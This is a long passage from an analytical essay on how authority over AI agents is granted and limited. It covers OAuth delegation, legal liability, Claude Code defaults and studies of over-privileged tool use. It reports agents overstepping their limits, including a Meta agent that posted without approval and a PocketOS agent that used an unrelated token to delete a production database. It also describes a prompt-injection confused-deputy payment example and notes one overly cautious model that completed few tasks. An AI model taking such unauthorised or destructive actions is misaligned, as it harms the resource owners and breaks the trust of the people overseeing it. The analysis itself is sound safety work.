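The phrase "with proper tools and access" matters because a model with a Critical rating cannot attack a network from a chat window that has no network tool. Supporters of the application view can therefore fairly object that one rating covers both harmless and dangerous products. But a developer that sells a model through an API cannot know what tools its customers will connect, so it makes sense to rate the model by what it could do in the most dangerous plausible product and to treat the rating as a reason for precaution. The rating provides very little information about what any particular agent is allowed to do.

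The safeguards also complicate the argument. The model's capability triggers monitoring and filters, but they are software around the model, not changes to it. They differ from a deployer's permissions in purpose, and the developer can apply them across many customers' products at once. A filter can block a request for help with a cyberattack, but it normally has no access to the deployer's rule that refunds over $100 need a manager's approval. A capability rating also doesn't measure whether a model stays within its instructions, which is where GPT-6.1 Astra fell short.

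### Harm through text alone

The fourth argument concerns products that seem to need no permissions. Even if a model has no authority to act, a person who does can act on what it writes, as when a clerk pays a false invoice on a chatbot's advice. The risk depends on how much models' writing influences people and how much it helps them do things they couldn't do otherwise.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested persuasion in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position, had a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated the position again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching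 them. The AI systems still shifted opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence compared with a control conversation, and a conversation with the AI raised it by about 21 pence. The stakes were tiny, but the model influenced how people spent real money without having a payment tool.

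The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Among those who re-rated their opinions, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. This weakens any claim that one conversation changes people's views permanently, but it is less reassuring about decisions that take effect at once, such as a payment or a change to a computer system.

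The application side's best reply also comes from Hackenburg and colleagues. When they had the AI roughly match the debaters' message length and the time they took to send messages, its advantage over debaters who had trained against it fell from 4.1 points to 0.0. This is probably because the restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted one. So the persuasiveness of a chat product depends partly on settings that a deployer controls. But the models followed the instruction to write short messages only loosely, and the researchers had to reset the target length each day to bring the average into line. A deployer that wanted a firm limit would have to enforce it in software.

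The evidence on dangerous skills is weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on tasks that model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group could use the internet. The other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without safety classifiers. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), a difference that was not significant.

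With so few completions, the trial couldn't rule out a substantial effect in either direction (the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups was 0.24 to 2.62). There were hints of a modest benefit. The group with models did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of significance) and got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

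The application side can read this as support, since the hard part was physical work that text cannot do. I think that is right about mid-2025 models and most of these tasks. But the models frequently gave participants wrong genetic sequences and reagents, and later models may do so less often, so the result may not hold for models with a High biology rating. A deployer also has less to control here, because a chat product's answer reaches the reader without any approval step. Safety therefore depends mostly on the developer's filters and the model's own refusals, and the trial removed the filters.

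In a March 2026 incident at Meta, first reported in The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, an employee posted a technical question on an internal forum and an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. An employee then followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could see sensitive company and user data they were not authorised to view. Meta rated the incident at its second-highest level of severity but said that "no user data was mishandled". Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* cites a source who saw no evidence that anyone had taken advantage of the access.

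Meta's defence was close to the application view. Its spokesperson said the agent had only answered a question, and that the breach would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the answer had known better or done other checks. A disclaimer also showed that the answer came from a bot. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, drew the opposite conclusion in ITPro. He said the agent "didn't need privileged access to cause a breach", only a person who trusted its output.

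Both are partly right. The employee had the authority to change the system and the agent did not. But relying on people to catch errors is a weak safeguard. In the persuasion experiments, the share of a partner's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt the partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). Those people were members of the public discussing policy, so engineers checking technical advice may do better. Engadget also says Meta's internal report mentioned other, unspecified issues that contributed to the breach.

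Meta could have made the agent wait for approval before posting, and could have required a second person to review changes to data access. The review would probably have helped more, because the engineer could have believed the agent's answer and posted it personally. The agent would then have stayed within its permissions, and the same employee could still have followed the same bad advice.

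## The case that authority is delegated by users and resource owners

The Meta employee who followed the agent's bad advice could change the system because Meta had given that employee access. People who trace authority to delegation look for whoever held each permission first. A scheduling assistant has no right of its own to read a mailbox, and a payment agent has no money of its own. Users and resource owners controlled the mailboxes and money before the application existed, and they delegate part of that control to it.

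### Delegated access, step by step

Many online services use OAuth, a set of internet standards that lets an application act for a user without learning the user's password. For example, a user can connect a scheduling assistant to a calendar at an email provider this way.

1. The assistant sends the user to the provider's login page with a list of the scopes it wants. A scope is a named kind of access, such as reading calendar events.
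2. The user logs in there, sees a consent screen that lists the scopes, and agrees or refuses.
3. If the user agrees, the provider issues an access token, a string of characters that represents the grant and normally expires after a set time.
4. The assistant attaches the token to each request.
5. The provider checks that the token is genuine, unexpired and broad enough for the request, and then applies its own rules about what this user may do.

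The OAuth standards use "resource owner" for the user, whose data is at stake, but here the email provider is the resource owner.

The resource owner makes the final decision. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) points out that a scope records the user's approval for a kind of action but doesn't define what the user may do. An agent with a token for reading calendars therefore can't open a colleague's private calendar if the user couldn't.

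An example with invented figures shows how the limits combine. An employee may pay invoices of up to $2,000. The employee lets an agent pay up to $500, and the deployer caps the agent at $300. If the software checks all three limits, the largest payment the agent can make is

$$\min(2{,}000,\; 500,\; 300) = 300 \text{ dollars}.$$

If the deployer removes its cap, the agent's limit rises only to $500, the employee's own limit. If the employer cuts the employee's limit to $100, the agent's limit also falls to $100, even though the application hasn't changed. This is the best argument for the delegation view, because an auditor who looked only at the application's settings would get the agent's limit wrong in both cases.

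### When the agent has its own account

Many agents run on a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. An administrator creates the account and sets its permissions, and the agent uses those permissions instead of the user's, no matter who makes the request.

Suppose the payment agent has a service account that can pay up to $50,000, and the same employee, whose limit is $2,000, asks it to pay $20,000. The bank receives a valid request from the agent's account that doesn't show the employee's limit, so it pays unless the application stops the request first. The application view is right about this arrangement, because only the application can connect the payment to the person who asked for it. An administrator still had to delegate the authority to pay up to $50,000, but that delegation doesn't specify which employees may use it.

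Companies used service accounts long before language models. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, explains why these accounts are riskier when agents use them. An ordinary service account runs a stable program against a fixed set of resources, whereas an agent chooses its tools as it goes, and text from outside the organisation can influence the choice.

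An agent can also impersonate its user, for example by working in a browser where the user is already logged in. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends replacing this with "on-behalf-of" delegation, in which the access token names both the user who granted access and the agent that uses it.

| Arrangement | Identity the resource owner sees | Whose permissions set the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
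| Impersonation | The user | The user's, in full |
| On-behalf-of token | The user and the agent | The part of the user's permissions that the token covers |
| Service account | The agent or its application | The account's, whoever made the request |

According to *AI Identity* (2026), organisations that apply OAuth to agents without changing it end up with agents that either impersonate users or use broad static keys, and both destroy the accountability that made OAuth useful. In one alternative, suited to agents that work while the user is away, the agent asks the identity provider (the service that confirms who users are) for access. The provider sends a consent prompt to a device the user registered earlier, and issues the agent a token if the user approves. An agent that controls the user's laptop ordinarily couldn't approve its own request, because the prompt appears on another device.

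*AI Identity* also describes a model in which the user, the agent and the service must establish trust pair by pair. A bank that trusts a customer would still have to verify the customer's agent. This would let resource owners refuse a particular agent while still serving its user, which is very difficult when the agent impersonates the user.

### Layers of authority

To trace a permission through a longer chain, Surapani and colleagues use a "principal hierarchy". A principal is any person, organisation or program whose authority matters to an action. Their hierarchy has five layers:

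| Layer | Principal | Role when a user asks for a summary of invoices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human user | Asks for the summary, and is the source of legitimate authority |
| 1 | Deployer | Chooses the model and tools, sets policy and issues credentials |
| 2 | Main agent | Interprets the request and plans the work |
| 3 | Sub-agents | Handle parts of the work, such as reading attachments |
| 4 | Tools and outside services | Hold the inbox and carry out any payment |

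Authority should shrink, or at least not grow, as it passes down through the layers. The user and the deployer both limit it, since a user may request something the deployer prohibits, and a deployer may offer tools that a particular user has no right to use. The model appears only in the middle layers, where it proposes actions but cannot authorise them, as under the gate in *AGENTCAP*.

Surapani and colleagues illustrate the danger with an example of a confused deputy. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request for a payment. The main agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The sub-agent has a valid credential and makes the payment. The payment service can confirm who called it, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

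In this example, no software check failed and each credential was genuine, but the user never authorised a payment. The agent was technically permitted to pay but had no authority from anyone entitled to give it. Looking only at the deployed application obscures this difference, because its settings allowed the payment.

Surapani and colleagues respond by tracking where information came from as well as who passed authority to whom. The agent may read the inbox, but text in the inbox cannot authorise it to act. Under their proposal, an agent that has just read untrusted text would need fresh authorisation before it could write or send anything.

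The practical difficulty is where to check an agent's authority. Controls close to the model have more information about the task but are easier to bypass than controls at the resource. A bank can reliably block a payment, but it may not know whether the customer asked the agent only for a summary. For the bank to know, each request would have to carry evidence of the whole chain of delegation, and few organisations can supply it. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments.

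Their proposed hierarchy draws on existing literature, and they have not tested the full scheme in a working deployment. They also say that model training reduces the number of unauthorised proposals, which leaves fewer for the outside checks to catch.

### Delegation that software can check

Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei's Heisenberg Research Center, try to turn delegation into rules that a program can evaluate at each request. They set six requirements:

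- An agent has its own identity and works only under a delegation from a user.
- Agents act according to the permissions they receive through delegation, which works like a contract with conditions and purposes.
- Every access check covers both the agent's identity and the authority it currently inherits.
- The system records enough for somebody to trace an action afterwards.
- Decisions take account of context, such as time and location.
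- The rules reuse an organisation's existing permissions and don't start again for agents.

A delegation can cover everything the delegator is allowed to do, or only some actions or resources. It can expire, depend on a condition, limit how many times agents may pass it on, or require approval from several people.

Their central rule is an intersection. For a folder $o$, let $S(o)$ be the agents with a live session in the part of the organisation that the folder belongs to. Let $D(o)$ be the agents connected, through an unbroken chain of delegations, to a human who may view the folder. An agent $a$ may view the folder only if

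$$a \in S(o) \cap D(o).$$

In one example, Bob may view an engineering folder and delegates to an agent for one hour. The agent has a session in the engineering scope, so it is in both sets and can read the folder. When the hour ends, the agent drops out of $D(o)$ and loses access. The same would happen if somebody removed Bob from the folder's list of viewers. Neither case involves a change to the model or the application.

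Ibrahim and Li use formal proofs and speed tests on large synthetic permission sets to show that the rule is consistent and that software can run it. But their design assumes a central trust domain that the agents can reach, which is much easier to arrange inside one company than between a customer, a software vendor and a bank. Their first requirement also does not obviously cover an agent that monitors servers overnight on its own service account. One could treat the company as the delegator, but then the delegation chain would no longer lead to a particular person.

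Withdrawing consent is also more complicated when users share an agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system called VERA in which a shared agent keeps its access while at least one independent chain of authorisation remains valid. This stops one person from disabling a tool that others rely on, but a user who withdraws consent may find the agent still working under someone else's consent.

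### What a grant leaves open

A valid delegation can be much broader than the user's request. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay $100 when the limit is $500. A $499 payment would be within the limit, but the user didn't authorise it. Similarly, a scope that permits sending email doesn't specify the recipient, the content or the reason. *Beyond OAuth* proposes deriving a narrow permission from each task.

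However, the model has to interpret the task. A user who writes "triage these tickets" states a goal, and the model works out the actions. Surapani and colleagues warn that a manipulated prompt could also make a task-based permission broader than the user intended. People who emphasise the model can therefore accept that users and resource owners set the limits, and still say that the model decides most of what the agent does within them.

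Permissions can also combine to allow something the user never considered. An assistant with access to a calendar, location data, emails and contacts might infer a relationship that no single source reveals. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism in the work they reviewed that uses the original task to limit such inferences. A token that outlasts its task creates another gap, because the agent can keep using it.

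These gaps weaken the delegation view more as a description of today's agents than as a standard for judging them. The $499 payment was wrong because it went beyond what the user asked, whatever the software allowed.

### How much freedom users give an agent

Users delegate authority through their habits as well as through formal consent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API and a separate set of Claude Code sessions. The API data covered thousands of customers, but Anthropic could see only individual calls. In Claude Code it could follow whole sessions, though for a single product.

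At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is less generous, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are consistent with the data, because interruptions nearly doubled but about 91% of turns still ran without one.

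The study also offers some evidence that the model alone does not determine autonomy. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic argues that turn length would have jumped with each new model if capability alone explained the increase. It suggests that experienced users came to trust the tool and tried more ambitious tasks, and that the product improved.

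This is reasonable evidence that the model alone doesn't explain the trend, but it doesn't show how much each of the other causes contributed. Users may adopt a new model gradually, which would smooth out some of its effect. A better model might also finish sooner and shorten turns. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, so the trend describes a very small share of use, and even that declined somewhat after mid-January while the user base doubled.

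The approval figures have another weakness. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged at least 4.9 a day. Such heavy users may have approved more freely from the start, so the rise could come partly from heavy users staying on, rather than from users growing more trusting.

The agent limited its own autonomy as well. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. About 11% of its stops were for approval or confirmation, and 12% were for missing credentials or access. Anthropic trains its models to ask when a task is ambiguous, so part of this behaviour comes from the model, but product features may affect it too.

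In Anthropic's API data, about 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to involve a human in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures are uncertain because a Claude model made the classifications, and manual checks found that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Anthropic also couldn't see whether customers reviewed actions later, or whether an apparently risky action was only a test.

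These findings are Anthropic's account of its own models and, in the most detailed cases, its own product. Anthropic also sells more use of its models when customers let agents run longer, so its claim that models can handle more autonomy than people give them calls for caution. The Decoder notes that OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive make similar arguments. Still, the study's main conclusion doesn't especially flatter the company. The study concludes that "the model, the user, and the product" together construct the autonomy an agent has in practice, so tests before release can't fully describe it.

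Automatic approval, though, changes only which actions wait for a person, not which accounts the agent can reach. The study is therefore good evidence that users shape an agent's freedom, but it provides little information about who supplied the underlying access.

### Who answers under European and Singaporean rules

A record of who delegated what doesn't settle who must remedy harm caused by a permitted action. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides duties by role. It treats a model as one component of an AI system, which also needs parts such as a user interface. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes.

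For example, one company might train a general-purpose model, a software firm might build a recruitment agent on it, and an employer might use the agent to rank applicants. The model's provider must document it and tell the software firm about its abilities and limits. If the model is powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate it and address those risks. The Act classifies this use as high-risk, so the software firm has the main duties for the recruitment system, including managing risks, designing the system to keep logs and making human oversight possible. The employer must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

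An employer that substantially modifies the recruitment system, or puts its own name on it, can take on the provider's duties. A company that turns a general assistant into a tool for ranking applicants may also become its provider for that purpose.

*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 report in The National Law Review, says that amendments in force since 27 July postpone the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The 2027 date applies to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and the 2028 date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Duties on providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. So for now the law places firmer duties on model developers than on the companies that build and use most high-risk applications.

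Surapani and colleagues also point out that a system in a listed field isn't high-risk if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless it profiles people. An agent that pays invoices would probably not be high-risk at all. They add that the Act prescribes outcomes such as traceability and oversight but no particular architecture. It therefore doesn't require an agent to carry an on-behalf-of token, and a court would still need other law to decide whether a user had authorised a payment.

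As a rule of thumb, Singapore's IMDA advises that users should not be able to give an agent greater permissions than they have themselves, and that organisations should record these delegations clearly. Under this guidance, which is voluntary, the organisations that deploy agents and the people who oversee them remain accountable for what the agents do.

It also divides the supply chain more finely than the EU Act does, into model developers, platform providers, the system providers or app developers that build agents, tooling providers, deployers and end users. One organisation may have several of these roles. A deployer that buys an agent should use its contracts to settle who handles matters such as security and data protection. If the contracts leave gaps, the deployer should reconsider whether the agent fits its risk tolerance.

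Within the deploying organisation, IMDA suggests that leaders decide which uses to permit, product teams build and test the agent, and users follow the usage policies. PwC Singapore applies this to an agent that drafts sections of internal reports. The person who owns the use case remains accountable for responsible use, a technical team watches for changes in the model, and specialists approve each draft before anyone relies on it. MSD, a pharmaceutical company, confines its suppliers' agents to the suppliers' own platforms by default as a precaution. A supplier's product can therefore come with permissions that MSD won't honour in its other systems, which fits the delegation view of a resource owner's role.

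### Agency law and the Air Canada chatbot

In common law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of a principal and under the principal's control. The agent has actual authority when they reasonably believe, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants the act done. The agent has apparent authority when the principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act.

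Suppose a company introduces a manager to suppliers as its buyer but privately forbids orders over $5,000. If the manager orders $8,000 of equipment, the order ordinarily binds the company, because the supplier could not have known about the limit. The company can take the matter up with the manager.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as a legal agent. If anything, this makes the user's position worse, because there is no human agent to hold responsible. The comparison with human agents also suggests that a limit in an AI agent's prompt gives a company little protection against a customer who never saw it.

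The issue arose with a chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a customer could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt booked at full price, and the airline refused to refund the difference.

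Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected the claim because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, so the airline was responsible for what the chatbot told customers. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. The tribunal awarded damages of C$650.88, plus interest and fees.

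The tribunal decided the Air Canada case on negligent misrepresentation, not agency, and its small-claims decisions don't bind other courts. The dispute involved only the airline and its customer, so it left open whether an airline could recover the money from a supplier. Still, under the tribunal's reasoning, a company can't avoid liability merely by showing that its agent acted outside its delegated authority. Air Canada had to pay even though nobody had given the chatbot power to change the fare policy, because the airline had put the chatbot in front of customers who could reasonably rely on it.

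### When one company fills most of the roles

The three views are easiest to tell apart when different companies train the model, build the product and use it. With Claude Code, Anthropic trains the model, writes the harness and chooses the default permissions, which it has changed since the February study.

From 14 August, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. In this mode, the classifier reviews proposed actions in place of most user approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that users had been approving 97% of permission prompts, which suggests that many weren't reading them. In October the company said it would extend the default to most of its other Claude apps the following week.

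Anthropic reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. But the testers were working in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Among real sessions that the company's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users chose their own modes, so differences between users may explain part of the gap.

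Supporters of the application view can point out that Anthropic changed which actions the agent may take without asking, for a great many users at once, and none of them had to grant anything new. Supporters of the delegation view can reply that the user's files and credentials still limit what the agent can do. Users can switch modes, and administrators can set a default for their organisation or turn auto mode off.

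The change also limited the agent in some ways. A quarter of interactive sessions were already starting in a mode that skips permission checks, whereas auto mode ignores user rules so broad that they would allow any code to run, and its classifier is designed never to approve sending secrets outside. A user who wants to send them must leave auto mode or run the command personally. The company's software can therefore refuse something a user has expressly allowed, which fits the claim that an application may narrow a grant but not widen it better than the stronger claim that it only passes on the user's authority.

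However, silence is poor evidence of consent. In February, users had to turn on automatic approval themselves. New users now get a form of it by default, and only the in-product notice connects the setting to anything they decided. Agency law relies on what the principal has communicated, and a person who never opened the settings has communicated very little about them. The low quality of manual approval is a fair reason to change the default, but it doesn't make the new default the user's decision.

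The case for delegation is stronger for business customers. Anthropic initially kept auto mode opt-in for Enterprise customers and said it would notify their administrators before changing the default. An administrator who receives that notice and leaves the setting alone has come closer to making a decision. In IMDA's terms, Anthropic is the model developer and system provider, while the customer is the deployer and remains accountable for the agent's actions.

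A hobbyist on a Pro plan has the same switch but no administrator. The EU Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so nobody is the deployer when a hobbyist uses Claude Code at home. Of the two, only Anthropic then has duties under the Act. Programming assistants aren't on the list of high-risk uses, so those duties mostly concern the model rather than the default permissions.

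## Does granted access limit what an agent does?

The application view and the delegation view both treat access as a limit on what an agent can do. If users and deployers grant an agent little access, a bad proposal from the model can do little harm. People who emphasise the model doubt that the limit is where users and deployers think it is, and several incidents in 2026 support them. In the best-documented incident involving an ordinary product, a small company lost its database for a weekend.

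### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that rental businesses, mostly car rental operators, use for reservations, payments and customer records. The cloud host Railway stored its production database, the live data its customers depend on. An AI agent deleted the database and its backups with a single request on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

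Most of the detail comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a long post on X. He describes this sequence:

1. An agent in Cursor, a coding product, was running Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the service.
2. It met a credential mismatch and set out, without asking, to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume.
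3. It looked for a token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
4. It sent Railway the deletion request. Railway asked for no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He says he did not know that it also worked for everything else in Railway's programming interface, including deleting live data.

Railway's own account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that nobody had told it to delete a database. The interface accepted the request as it would have from any program with a valid token.

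The evidence that the agent broke its instructions is weaker. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated a rule against destructive commands. Futurism warns that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. The warning is fair, because a model's explanation of an earlier action is new text, not a record of what caused it. The rule, as the agent quoted it, also covered only destructive *git* commands, which change a store of code. Crane says the quotation is consistent with Cursor's published instructions and his own project rules, but he doesn't reproduce the project rules. The instructions clearly weighed against the deletion, though they may not have mentioned it specifically.

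Reports differ on whether PocketOS recovered all its data. Crane first wrote that his newest usable backup was three months old. He spent the Saturday helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while people arrived to collect their cars. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes it as restored "apparently in full". Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the past few months, but its report closely follows Crane's first account, so it probably describes the situation before the recovery.

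Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", with full power. Abdelwahab replies that customers can choose tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and that this token had the broadest scope. He admits that Railway's token-creation process didn't make the choice obvious. Both are partly right, because the narrower tokens limit where they work, but Crane also wanted limits on what they can do. A token confined to staging would have protected the live database, but a token for managing the live service's domains presumably had to reach the live environment.

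### What each party could have prevented

| Party | What it could have done | Where that could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Stopped at the mismatch and asked | Nobody can guarantee that it asks every time |
| The product (Cursor) | Held the request for approval, or kept the agent away from unrelated files | A person may approve without reading, and a filter may not recognise an unusual request as destructive |
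| The customer (PocketOS) | Kept the token out of the agent's reach, and kept a backup elsewhere | The customer has to know what the token can do |
| The host (Railway) | Delayed the deletion, asked for confirmation, or offered tokens for one kind of action | A delay helps only if somebody notices in time |

Railway, the host, was in the strongest position to limit the damage, because every request to delete the volume had to go through it. Its website already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. With that delay in place, PocketOS could have undone the deletion even if the model, Cursor and Crane had all acted as they did. This supports the delegation view's emphasis on resource owners. However, the delay protects only against deletion, and would not have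 helped if the agent had copied the customer records to an outside address.

Cursor's part is harder to judge. Crane quotes its documentation on "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop actions affecting production, and argues that they failed. But he doesn't say whether he had let the agent run commands without approval, which would have turned off the product's main check. If he hadn't, somebody approved the request, which is plausible given how rarely Claude Code users refuse one.

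PocketOS could have prevented the loss more easily than anyone else, by keeping the token somewhere the agent couldn't read. Darren Guccione argues this in IT Pro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, where he calls the deletion "an access control failure enabled by unconstrained autonomy". He runs Keeper Security, which sells password and access management. Crane says he would never have stored the token had he known its power. Crane has an obvious reason to stress his suppliers' faults, as Railway does to stress the token he chose.

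Railway now encourages customers to connect agents through its MCP server, which offers a fixed set of tools, short-lived tokens and a choice of projects. These limits apply only to what an agent does through the server. An agent that can read the user's files might still find an older token there, as this one did, so Abdelwahab's claim that an agent connected this way cannot "go rogue" is too strong.

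### Choosing more access than a task needs

When the agent at PocketOS met an obstacle, it sought more access. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this regularly. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated scenarios in areas such as databases, healthcare and government. Each scenario has a task and six tools, three with ordinary privileges and three with higher ones, and any of the six can complete the task alone. For example, an agent asked to change an employee's manager can use the personnel system, with its checks and notifications, or write directly to the employee database.

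Two AI models judged whether every tool was sufficient, and human reviewers then discarded doubtful scenarios. This matters because an agent with inadequate tools would have a good reason to use a stronger one. The ordinary tools at first return a temporary error unrelated to privilege, such as a failed connection.

Let $p(t)$ be the privilege level of tool $t$, and $U_i$ the set of sufficient tools that the agent has not yet ruled out at step $i$. Choosing a tool $t_h$ is over-privileged if

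$$\exists\, t_\ell \in U_i \quad \text{with} \quad p(t_\ell) < p(t_h).$$

Yang and colleagues count the scenarios in which an agent uses a higher-privilege tool within five turns while it still has an ordinary one left to try. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of scenarios. GPT-5.2 did so in 53 scenarios, or 9.7%. It chose a higher-privilege tool first in only 5 of those. In 13 it turned to one after a single ordinary tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed.

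Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce over-privileged choices. A safety-training method called AgentAlign cut one Qwen model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. A request for a change of manager is harmless, so training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to prevent over-privileged choices in handling it. Training aimed directly at privilege worked better, cutting another Qwen model's rate from 64.9% to 27.0%.

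In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues ran the same scenarios on eight models (*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*). They also counted agents that used a stronger tool only after trying each of the three ordinary tools once. The original measure leaves these agents out, although each ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt.

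| Model | Over-privileged choice, Yang and colleagues | Over-privileged choice, Parkinson and colleagues | Any use of a higher-privilege tool, Parkinson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% | 70.4% |
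| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% |

The last column is more worrying, since a model like Kimi K2.5 looks fairly restrained on the original measure but eventually used a stronger tool in most scenarios. Llama's low rate partly reflects a failure to finish the task, because Parkinson and colleagues found that it often called tools that didn't exist.

Parkinson and colleagues also ran three of the models with no tool failures. Qwen3-8B then used a higher-privilege tool in only 8.1% of scenarios and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B in 6.1%, so failures caused most of the excess in those two. Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 12.9% with or without failures. Telling Qwen3.5-397B how much privilege each tool carried and instructing it to use the least cut its over-privileged choices from 38.4% to 2.9%, but it still used a higher-privilege tool at some point in 39.3% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried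 each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, and it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. A model this cautious would probably have left the PocketOS database alone, but many users would find it frustrating.

Neither study tested Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case. The rates also don't measure how often agents overreach in real products, because the simulation makes every ordinary tool fail at first and always offers three stronger ones. The results do show that a model's choices affect what an agent does with the access it has been granted. Every tool was available to the agent, so an access check would have allowed all of these calls. A deployer could reduce the rate to zero by removing the stronger tools, and should do so where the task never needs them. That works only if the deployer knows every tool the agent has, and Crane didn't know that his domain token was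 one.

### Agents under test that reached outside systems

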